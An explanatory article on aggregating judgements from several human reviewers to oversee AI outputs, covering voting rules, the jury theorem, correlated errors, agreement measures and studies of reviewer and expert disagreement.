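# Aggregating many human judgements in real time to oversee AI systems

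## What it means to combine judgements in real time

In AI oversight, people check, correct or stop what an AI system produces or does. Often one qualified person does this alone, but several people can also judge the same output and combine their judgements into one verdict. They can vote, average their scores, discuss the output, or use a newer method such as a pointer on a screen that the whole group steers at once. Some of these methods keep the judges apart, while others require them to interact. The methods also differ greatly in speed, which matters most when the AI system is about to act.

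In May 2024, Google researchers published a paper on Med-Gemini, a medical AI model, in which the model examined a brain scan and reported an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". The brain has basal ganglia and a basilar artery, but no basilar ganglia. *Google's Med-Gemini AI Hallucinates Nonexistent Brain Structure in Medical Paper* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, reports that the paper's authors and reviewers missed the error. Futurism reports that over a year passed before anyone caught it.

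Suppose a hospital wants to check reports like this one before they reach patients' files. It could send each report to a single neurologist whose verdict is final. If she reads "basal" where the text has "basilar", the error goes through. It could instead send the report to nine clinicians who have no contact with one another, and count their votes. If three notice the wrong word and six do not, the majority passes the report despite three correct objections. Or the hospital could put the same nine on a call, where one of the three points out the word, the others look again, and enough of them change their votes to reject the report. Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, credit the success of open discussion to this process, because argument lets people weigh the evidence behind an opinion, while a vote gives them only the opinion. But a senior colleague on the call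 could also dismiss the word as an obvious typing slip, and the three might then drop their objection.

The nine clinicians start with the same knowledge in both arrangements, so any difference in the verdict comes from how the hospital combines what they know. The verdict also depends on the counting rule. If one objection were enough to send a report back, the separate vote would have caught the error, but the hospital would also send back many reports needlessly.

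Neither arrangement helps much with shared errors, where everyone makes the same mistake for the same reason. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate teaching videos. The narration of one video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, so a vote would have unanimously approved it, though one person said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Such errors may be common with fluent AI text, because people who skim it will tend to miss the same things. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who skimmed answers and matched keywords, and so gave mostly positive scores even to contradictory or outdated content.

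### The tasks of an overseer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns oversight duties into questions for employers. These duties include interpreting outputs correctly, overriding them, and staying alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

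At least five different jobs fit under this definition, and a way of combining judgements that suits one may fail at another.

Scoring means placing an output on a scale of quality. Reasonable people will give different scores, and the average is usually a sensible summary. Averaging is less reliable for catching errors, because one person may know the decisive fact and the average can hide it, as in the six-to-three vote above.

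Other cases reach a group because earlier reviewers disagreed. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* gives the example of a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are right. Another fails it because a citizen who followed it would miss the deadline. Adding more reviewers wouldn't settle the disagreement, since the first two are judging different things. Someone must first decide what the answer was supposed to achieve. Setting such rules is a separate job, and often there is no correct answer to test a group's decision against. When there is none, the question is partly whose preferences should count.

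The last job, stopping an action, has a deadline and requires somebody with the authority to act. When Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring system to test their framework, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. Nine overseers could make that worse unless a rule sets in advance how many objections halt the system.

### Three meanings of "real time"

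Gaube and colleagues use "real-time oversight" to mean that a person can halt, modify or override a single output before harm occurs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. They call it systemic oversight when a designer watches for declining performance over many cases and eventually retrains the system. *Fortytwo* (2025), a paper on networks of AI models, uses "real time" differently. It describes swarm platforms that connect human participants "in real time", meaning that the participants react to one another as they answer.

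"Real time" can refer to three properties. Judges may interact at the same moment, a verdict may arrive within seconds or minutes, or a method may keep a standing result and recompute it as new judgements come in. A method can easily have one of these properties without the others. A two-hour panel has simultaneous interaction but a slow verdict. If nine people each press a button within thirty seconds, without seeing the other answers, the verdict is fast but there is no interaction. A public ranking of chatbots changes continuously, though its voters may never meet and no vote blocks the answer on the screen.

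We can therefore classify each method by whether the judges influence one another and how soon there is a verdict. Three terms in the table need defining. Plain pooling takes a vote or an average of judgements that people made without contact with one another. Linked conversations split a large discussion into many small groups, with AI agents carrying points from one group to the next. A bridging score is a rating that rewards approval from people who usually disagree.

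| Method | Do the judges influence one another? | How soon is there a verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Single expert reviewer | There is only one judge | When the expert gets to it |
| Plain pooling | No | When the last answer is in, which can be fast |
| Swarm with a shared pointer | Yes, continuously | Seconds to minutes |
| Panels and linked conversations | Yes, through argument | At the end of the session |
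| Public votes on chatbot answers | Very little | The ranking changes continuously, but it concerns models and not single answers |
| Bridging scores | Little, since people rate separately | The score changes continuously, and one item may wait hours or days |
| Crowds steering a running system | Usually, since all see how the system responds | Seconds |

Only the rows with a fast verdict are candidates when an AI agent is about to delete files, but speed hardly matters when deciding what the agent may ever delete.

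### Measuring how well people judge

To score judges, a study needs a reference standard, the answer it treats as correct. Researchers may plant a known error, wait for the outcome, ask an expert to adjudicate, or take the consensus of several people. The choice can change the result. In the *EduPanel* study, an AI judge also rated the videos on a scale from 1 to 5. It was off by 0.55 points on average when the reference was the decision of one researcher, who had read the AI's commentary before deciding. Against a consensus of the 12 human raters, who had scored without seeing the AI, it was off by 0.85, about the same as the median rater at 0.87. A consensus, however, repeats any error the raters share. Readers often cannot tell how researchers built the standard. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined 284 papers with human evaluations and found that only about 30% reported how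 they resolved disagreements between annotators.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference standard. It is the most common measure and, for oversight, the most misleading, because most outputs are usually fine. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a hallucination rate of 1.47% in clinical summaries written by language models. If 1.47% of summaries contained hallucinations, a reviewer who approved every summary without reading it would be more than 98% accurate while catching none of the hallucinations.

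Sensitivity and specificity remove the problem by treating faulty and sound outputs separately. Sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer lets through. Dong and colleagues planted 26 wrong scores among their AI judge's scores. The human raters caught 44% of them and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores, a sensitivity of 0.44 and a specificity of 0.90. At those rates, reviewers checking 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty, would catch 44 faults, miss 56 and wrongly flag 90 sound outputs. Their accuracy would be 85.4%, lower than the 90% someone would score by flagging nothing.

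Overall accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of mistakes people make. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, one of the studies closest to real AI oversight, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-relevant tasks. Illingworth (2026) reports in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* that overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% for people alone to 61.7% with one AI assistant and 64.5% with another. But when the AI was wrong, the share of errors people caught fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

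Both rates are necessary. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), an automated judge of AI agents wrongly failed only 1.8% of good work but wrongly passed 39.9% of bad work, so it would have looked excellent to anyone who checked only its false alarms. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. These results may be a strong case for pooling, but Litvak did not measure false positives. This omission matters because adding reviewers can never lower sensitivity when a catch by any one of them counts, and even a reviewer who objected to every sentence would find all 100 errors.

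AUC, the area under the curve, applies when reviewers rate how suspicious an output is instead of answering yes or no. It is the probability that a reviewer rates a randomly chosen faulty output as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The raters in *EduPanel* reached 0.77. AUC does not depend on how suspicious a reviewer must be before raising an alarm, so it is more useful for comparing reviewers than for predicting what they will stop.

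The Brier score applies when judges state probabilities. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability that an output is faulty and o is 1 if it turns out faulty and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A reviewer who says 0.8 about a faulty output scores 0.04, while one who says 0.8 about a sound output scores 0.64. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Confident errors raise the score sharply, so a group that becomes overconfident through discussion will score worse.

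Kappa measures agreement between judges beyond what chance would give:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each flag 10% of outputs. If they flagged at random, they would both flag an output 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 0.82. If they agree on 88% of outputs, kappa is 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33. Despite the 88% agreement, each reviewer flags only 40 of every 100 outputs that the other flags.

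Kappa is unstable when there are few cases. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared a human annotator's decisions about whether to intervene with an automated overseer's on 60 episodes of AI agents at work. The annotator had pressed the wrong key three times, and correcting those answers raised kappa from 0.791 to 0.921. Even a perfect kappa doesn't rule out everyone being wrong, as the 12 raters of the cell-division video were.

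### Three comparisons

Whichever measure a study uses, the group's score means little without a comparison. A study of interacting judges should compare the group's score with those of its average member, its best member or an outside expert, and the result of simply pooling the same people's separate answers.

In research on teams, a group shows weak synergy when it outperforms its average member and strong synergy when it outperforms its best member (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014, *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*). Strong synergy is hard to achieve, and *Cognitive Distance, Absorptive Capacity and Group Rationality* notes that groups are often less rational than their most rational member.

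Weak synergy, in which a group beats its average member, is almost no evidence of interaction, because people who never meet can produce it. With probabilities, the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the forecasters minus the variance of their forecasts, so the average forecast beats the average member whenever the members disagree. For example, suppose two reviewers put the chance that an output is faulty at 0.9 and 0.5, and it is faulty. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, while their mean forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09.

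Votes carry no such guarantee, but the gain can be larger. If nine reviewers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time, by the same reasoning as the jury theorem. If the nine instead discuss each case and reach the right verdict 85% of the time, someone could truthfully report that the group beat its average member by 15 points, even though it did about five points worse than it would have by voting without discussion.

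Comparing the group with its best member is more demanding, but easy to get wrong. If nine equally skilled reviewers, each right 70% of the time in the long run, take a 20-item test, the top score will typically be around 85% through luck alone. A study that picks its best member after the test therefore compares the group with an inflated score, and with someone a hospital could not have identified beforehand. An outside expert whom the researchers choose in advance is a fairer comparison, and is the person an organisation would actually employ.

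Yet even when a group outperforms its best member, that does not show that interaction helped. Bang and Frith cite studies of skin and breast cancer diagnosis in which doctors judged independently, without discussion, and their majority view was more accurate than the best doctor.

For any method that puts judges in contact, the most important comparison is with plain pooling, using the same people, material and time. In many designs, members answer alone, interact, then answer again, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the item twice rather than from interacting. Dong and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their experiment. Their raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores and reasons, but no rater did the second round without the AI, so practice could account for some of the gain. A group study can control for this by having some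 members answer twice alone and pooling their second answers.

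## When a group should beat one expert, and when it should not

The argument for replacing one expert with several less skilled judges comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, a 1785 result in probability theory. The theorem applies to a jury voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose all jurors are equally skilled, each is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, so that one juror's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. Then the majority is right more often than any single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows.

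If an odd number n of judges are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of judges who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for larger groups and other levels of skill.

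| Number of judges | Majority right if each judge is right 70% of the time | If each is right 60% of the time | If each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 71.0% | 29.0% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 73.3% | 26.7% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 84.6% | 15.4% |

Seven judges who are each right 70% of the time therefore beat an expert who is right 85% of the time, but five such judges, who are right 83.7% of the time as a group, would not. The gain depends heavily on individual skill, since even 25 judges at 60% fall just short of the same expert. The theorem also applies only when a correct answer exists, so it doesn't cover a group deciding what a chatbot's rules should be.

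### Competence on faulty outputs

A judge who is right 70% of the time overall can still be wrong most of the time on one kind of output. If each judge sees through a persuasive wrong answer only 40% of the time, a majority vote of nine judges would reject it 26.7% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 would reject it only 15.4% of the time. The theorem works in reverse when each judge is right less than half the time, so adding judges makes the verdict less accurate.

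People who check AI answers outside their own field can easily score below 50% on two-choice questions that the AI gets wrong. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the constructed language Lojban. Participants could question a 2023 OpenAI model, which they knew was right most of the time. For each participant, the model had got exactly one of the four questions wrong when the researchers asked it directly. Only 72 participants (37.5%) answered that question correctly, and in 20 of those cases the model had switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. Many of the other 52 had caught the model contradicting itself, but Recchia and colleagues warn that this would probably fail against a model whose errors are consistent.

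Majority voting can also hide this weakness. Suppose nine people like the *EduPanel* raters, who caught 44% of wrong scores and falsely flagged 10% of correct ones, voted on each score. With independent errors and equally difficult items, their majority would catch only 36% of the wrong scores, because each rater catches fewer than half of them, but it would almost never flag a correct one. If one score in ten were wrong, overall accuracy would rise from 85% to 93%, even though the group caught fewer errors than one rater.

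The problem goes away if three objections out of nine are enough to reject a score. The same group then catches 84% of the wrong scores and rejects 5% of the correct ones, which beats a single rater on both measures. So judges who miss most errors can still make a good group, but only if they object to faulty outputs clearly more often than to sound ones and the rule doesn't require too many objections.

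### Errors that judges share

Finding competent judges is easier than keeping their judgements independent. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* notes that the favourable theoretical results on group accuracy depend on estimates being independent or negatively correlated, and on a good rule for combining them.

The cost of correlated errors is easiest to calculate when judges give scores and the group takes the average. Suppose each of n judges has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

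variance of the average error = σ² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m independent judges it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When the correlation r between judges' errors is 0.3, 25 judges count as 25/8.2, or about three independent judges. Recruiting more people barely helps, because the effective number of judges, m, can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 here. Making the judges' errors less alike helps much more. At r = 0.1, the same 25 judges count as about seven.

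The formula is only a rough guide for votes, because the result depends on what causes the correlation. For example, 25 judges might each be right 70% of the time. On 30% of outputs they all copy one colleague, who is also right 70% of the time, and they judge the rest independently. The correlation between their errors is then 0.3, and their majority is right about 90% of the time.

Now suppose nobody copies, but half the outputs are easy and half are misleading. Each judge is right on 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the misleading ones. The judges still average 70% and the correlation is still about 0.3, but their majority is right only 65% of the time, worse than one judge alone. Reviewing fluent AI text is probably closer to this second case.

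Reading the AI's answer before judging may add to the problem. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions in the same four fields. For each question, participants stated how likely each answer was, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, participants became more confident in its answers, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits existing beliefs. A participant who confirmed one true detail in GPT-4's argument may have taken it as support for the whole answer.

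The spread of scores in the experiment offers weak evidence about how similar the judges' errors were, though the experiment did not measure this directly or pool their answers. Participants who saw only GPT-4's answer and argument averaged 74%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If all questions had been equally hard, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points, so these participants probably missed many of the same questions. However, the standard deviation was 6 points among participants who also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

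Another ten people did the research without AI help. They averaged 73%, almost the same, but their scores varied far more, and two scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show whether pooling works better when judges haven't seen the AI's answer, but this would be cheap to test.

Showing judges the case for both sides may also help. In the first experiment, half of the participants read the model's arguments for each of the two answers before questioning it. They did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong, but overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

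### Weighing votes by reliability

Counting votes equally makes sense only when the judges are equally reliable. When they are not, Bayes' rule gives the best weights, provided that their errors are independent. Suppose an output is as likely to be faulty as sound. If a judge who is right with probability p calls it faulty, the odds that it is faulty are multiplied by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so each vote should have the weight

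w = ln(p / (1 − p))

An expert who is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20. A judge who is right 65% of the time has a weight of 0.62. Three such judges who agree have a combined weight of 1.86, so the expert should overrule them, but four have 2.48 and should overrule the expert. Someone who is right 50% of the time gets zero weight, and someone below 50% gets negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other answer.

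Most outputs are sound, so the sum should not start at zero. If one output in ten is faulty, it should start at ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20. An objection from the 90% expert then raises the chance of a fault only to 50%. Whether to stop the output at that point depends on how much harm a fault would do compared with a needless stop.

The weights should also reflect that people may be better at recognising sound outputs than faulty ones. For the *EduPanel* raters, an objection has a weight of ln(0.44/0.10), or 1.48, and an approval ln(0.56/0.90), or −0.47. One objection is therefore worth about three approvals, so three objections can outweigh six approvals when faulty and sound outputs are equally common. If only one in ten outputs is faulty, four objections are needed to outweigh six approvals.

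All of this requires knowing how reliable each judge is. Bang and Frith say that groups often infer this from status or from how confident someone sounds. Neither is a safe guide, and they note that people tend to be overconfident on hard problems and underconfident on easy ones. An organisation could instead plant known errors and record who catches them, but for many AI outputs nobody has a reliable way to establish the correct answer.

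Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) gives a method for estimating the correct answers and the judges' reliability together. The method can start by provisionally treating the majority vote on each output as correct. It then estimates how often each judge flags the outputs labelled faulty and how often they flag those labelled sound. It uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each output is faulty, giving more weight to the more reliable judges. The new probabilities are used to re-estimate the judges' rates, and the two steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

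For example, suppose one reviewer agrees with the provisional answers 90% of the time and two others agree 60% of the time. When the first reviewer calls an output faulty and the other two call it sound, the first has a weight of 2.20 against their combined 0.81. The next round will therefore treat that output as probably faulty, which raises the estimate of the first reviewer's reliability. An organisation needs a backlog of outputs that several people have judged before it can estimate these weights, but it can then apply them to new votes immediately.

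The basic method is again weak when the judges' errors are not independent, because it treats agreement as evidence of skill. If six of nine clinicians keep passing the same kind of error and three keep objecting, the method will rate the three as unreliable and give their objections less weight. Mixing in a few outputs with known faults would help to reveal this.

### What contact does to the judges' errors

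Swarms, panels and linked conversations make people's judgements less independent in exchange for other possible benefits. Two experiments are central to the dispute over whether this trade is worthwhile. Both asked people to estimate facts rather than judge AI outputs, so their tasks are closer to scoring an output than to catching a fault in one.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, recruited 144 students in Zurich and divided them into groups of 12. Each student sat alone at a computer and answered six questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. They estimated each answer five times and earned money for accurate estimates. Between estimates, they saw no one else's answers for two of the questions, the group's average for another two, and everyone's estimates for the last two.

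When students saw what others had answered, their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The correct answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, so someone relying on that range would have been more likely to be misled. The students nevertheless became more confident. An overseer who takes agreement among reviewers as a sign of accuracy could become overconfident in the same way.

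The result is better for individuals. A group's average gains accuracy from the spread of its members' estimates, so if the spread shrinks and the group's error stays the same, the members must have become more accurate on average. Farrell's reanalysis of the Zurich data, cited in Becker's dissertation *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), confirmed this. Contact made the average student more accurate, but pooling the students' first estimates would have been about as accurate as pooling their later ones.

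*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reached a more favourable conclusion with a larger experiment. In it, 1,360 people recruited online estimated quantities from images, such as the number of sweets in a jar. Everyone gave three estimates. 320 people never saw anyone else's estimates, while the other 1,040 were placed in networks of 40 and, after each of the first two rounds, saw the average estimate of the people connected to them. In half of the networks, everyone had the same number of connections. In each of the others, one person had far more connections than anyone else.

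Becker reports that in the equal networks, the error of the group's median fell by 12%, the error of its mean by 10%, and the average individual error by 23%. People who answered alone improved by only 3%, and their group averages did not become significantly more accurate, so practice cannot explain the gain. The likely explanation is that people with better first estimates changed them less and so had more influence on the group's final estimate, much as if their answers had been weighted by reliability.

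The networks with one dominant member did not reliably improve. Their estimates moved towards that person's first estimate, whether or not this brought them closer to the truth. The same could happen on a hospital call where everyone listens to one senior clinician.

Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size, and this seems plausible. But giving everyone equal connections does not guarantee a benefit. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of contact depends jointly on how centralised the network is and how the first estimates are distributed. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, contact can draw people more tightly around the wrong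 value when most of them start with the same bias.

Yes-or-no verdicts carry a further risk. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, argue that contact between group members tends to enlarge whichever majority exists at the start, because people in the minority are more likely to switch. This can happen even when the group's numerical estimates improve. In their hypothetical example, a team must decide whether building a database would cost more than buying one for $100,000. Building is actually cheaper. After discussion, the team's average estimate of the building cost falls from $132,500 to $120,000, which is closer to the truth, but the share of members who wrongly think building costs more rises from 60% to 80%. This is because two people whose estimates were just below $100,000 move above it as they shift towards the average.

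Becker and colleagues therefore recommend keeping judges independent if the group must vote, and letting them exchange information if it can decide another way, such as by averaging estimates. In AI oversight, enlarging a majority can do harm even when the same side would have had the majority anyway. Suppose a report is rejected if three of nine clinicians object. If three notice a wrong word, but two withdraw their objections after seeing six approvals, the report is no longer rejected. Recording every vote before the clinicians have any contact preserves those objections, and still lets them discuss their reasons, as well as their votes and numbers, afterwards.

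### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some AI outputs draw on so many fields that no single person can judge the whole answer. A cardiologist, for example, may be unable to say what a patient has, but can often say that it is not a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a method for measuring an AI system's accuracy in this situation.

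The method uses multiple-choice questions with K possible answers and assigns a specialist to each answer. Each question goes to one of these specialists, chosen at random, who says only whether the answer in their field is correct. If the specialist says yes, the researchers know the correct answer; if not, they know that this answer is wrong and check whether the AI chose it.

Let q be the share of these rejected cases in which the AI avoided the answer that the specialist had ruled out. An AI that is right always avoids it. An AI that is wrong has chosen one of K − 1 wrong answers, any of which the specialist was equally likely to have ruled out, so it avoids the rejected one with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Solving for the AI's accuracy A gives

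A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four possible answers, an AI that avoids the rejected answer 90% of the time (q = 0.9) has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Avoiding a wrong answer is much easier than finding the right one, so q alone would overstate the system's accuracy.

A specialist who rules out one option provides less information than a known correct answer, so the method needs more responses. At 70% accuracy with four options, about 386 rejections give the same precision as 100 known correct answers. With ten options, it takes about 1,240. Yin and colleagues also combine the rejections with any correct answers the specialists confirm, and report that the approach worked on medical and financial benchmarks. The method relies on specialists being right about their own fields, so a cardiologist who wrongly rules out heart disease would distort the estimate.

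This method measures a system's accuracy over many questions and does not approve any single output. An answer that one specialist has not ruled out may still be wrong in a field that nobody checked. To get a verdict on one output, an overseer could send it to a specialist in the field of the AI's answer, so that a cardiologist checks every diagnosis of heart disease. But the specialist would no longer be chosen at random, so these checks could not be used in the accuracy formula, and each verdict would again depend on one expert.

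## Single experts and pooled reviewers compared

If an organisation sends each AI output to a single expert, the verdict may depend on which expert is available. In several recent studies, two or more people judged the same AI outputs separately, which gives a rough idea of how often a second reviewer would have disagreed with the first.

### How often experts agree about AI output

For *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 computer science researchers to compare research proposals written by AI systems. Each researcher saw two proposals in their own area, without knowing which systems had produced them, and chose the better one, called a tie or marked both as bad. In 3,888 comparisons, at least two researchers judged the same pair. They agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time and on feasibility 53.8% of the time, with ties counting as half a vote for each side.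 Random guessing would have scored about 51% under a similar method that Chen and colleagues used to score AI judges.

The paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.61, which is much more encouraging. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless many of the disagreements were between a tie and a preference rather than between opposite preferences. Even so, one researcher's choice was a poor predictor of another's.

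Doctors agree more often than this about chatbot answers, but still not reliably. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors from HealthBench, a 2025 dataset for evaluating medical AI. For each judgement, a doctor read a chatbot's answer to a health question and decided whether it met one written criterion. Usually two doctors judged the same answer on the same criterion, and they disagreed 22.5% of the time. Since doctors marked criteria as met in 77% of their judgements, they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.36.

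Replacing a few doctors would do little to reduce disagreement. Differences in how strict the doctors were explained just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Missing information mattered more, as doctors split on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but on only 13.2% of cases without any such uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, with doctors splitting on 13.4% of those cases. Giving reviewers the patient's history may therefore improve agreement more than replacing the reviewers, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

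Some of the disagreement may also come from individual doctors being inconsistent. No doctor in the dataset graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure this. They cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Agreement also depends on what people judge. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, two annotators rated AI agents that try to explain how parts of a language model work. In *What Users Cannot See*, two clinically trained experts rated emotional support from AI systems on three qualities.

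| What the two judges rated | Source | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of an AI agent on its task | *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) | 0.96 |
| Quality of the agent's description | *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* | 0.80 |
| Whether a proposed experiment fully tests the agent's hypothesis | *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* | 0.46 |
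| Emotional support: "Soothe" | *What Users Cannot See* (2026) | 0.80 |
| Emotional support: "Reframe" | *What Users Cannot See* | 0.69 |
| Emotional support: "Endorse" | *What Users Cannot See* | 0.40 |

The lowest of these kappas is very uncertain because it is based on only 60 examples of emotional support, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.64. But the pattern in the AI agent study makes sense, because two people can easily agree on whether a final answer is right, but much less easily on whether an experiment would prove anything. Overseers will often face the harder kind of question. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compared two groups of doctors grading answers from Chinese medical models, found that difficult cases often involved answers that were broadly plausible but lacked explicit advice on when to seek emergency care or which medicines to avoid.

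High agreement can be misleading when there are few faults to disagree about. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two legal annotators rated AI-written text about court judgments from 1 to 5 and came within one point of each other at least 89% of the time on every scale, but they gave most items the same high rating. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checking a language model's annotations agreed 92.6% of the time, yet their kappa was 0.067. They considered nearly everything correct, so they would have agreed about 92% of the time by chance. Neither result shows whether the experts would agree on a faulty output.

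Sometimes reviewers disagree because they have read the instructions differently. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), five annotators judged whether the same 30 AI outputs stayed within the scope of the task. One annotator marked 1 output as below target, while another marked 13. An organisation relying on just one of these two would have failed either 3% or 43% of the outputs, depending on which it chose.

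### Scoring a crowd against experts who disagree

Disagreement among experts also makes it harder to measure a crowd's accuracy. Most studies use expert verdicts as the reference standard, so a crowd that gets the answer right can be marked wrong when the experts are mistaken.

Suppose a crowd is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and researchers score it by how often it agrees with an expert who is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 72% of questions and both are wrong on 2%, so the crowd scores 74%. Even a perfect crowd would score only 80%. A second expert who was also right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would score 68%, so the crowd's 74% doesn't show that it is worse than an expert. A fair comparison therefore scores the crowd and another expert against the same reference.

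This comparison can still favour the expert unfairly. Experts with similar training may make the same mistakes, so a second expert can score well by repeating the first one's errors, while a crowd that avoids those errors would lose marks.

Studies that average several experts into one reference risk the opposite bias. *What Users Cannot See* compared AI judges with the mean rating of its two experts, and warns that a judge can agree with the average more than the experts agree with each other, because averaging removes some of each person's quirks. A crowd or an AI judge can therefore appear better than the experts when it is not.

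Chen and colleagues' results illustrate how much the choice of comparison matters. Their best AI judge matched the researchers' preferences on overall quality 72.6% of the time, and they conclude that AI judges cannot yet reliably reproduce expert preferences. But the researchers matched one another only 56.8% of the time, which suggests that no judge, human or AI, could have come close to 100%. The two figures may not cover the same comparisons, so they don't prove that the AI judge was better than a second researcher.

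Researchers also have to decide what to do with disputed items. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases have exactly two judges, so most disputes are ties. A third expert could break the tie, or the two judges could discuss it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* took the lower of the two scores as correct, which suits oversight if missing a fault is worse than raising a false alarm. Dropping disputed items is simplest, but it makes the test easier and removes the outputs on which a second opinion might matter most.

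### Doctors who diagnose separately

Medical diagnosis is useful for this comparison because there is often a correct answer that doesn't depend on a vote among the participants. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise diagnosis. For each case, the researchers randomly drew ten answers given separately, treated one as the individual, and pooled two to nine of the others. The reference standard was the diagnosis the case writer had in mind.

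People could rank several possible diagnoses. A diagnosis received one point for each person who ranked it first, half a point for each who ranked it second and a third of a point for each who ranked it third. If three doctors have different first choices but all rank the same disease second, that disease gets 1.5 points and beats each first choice, which has only one. Pooling ranked lists can therefore produce an answer that no member of the group would have given alone.

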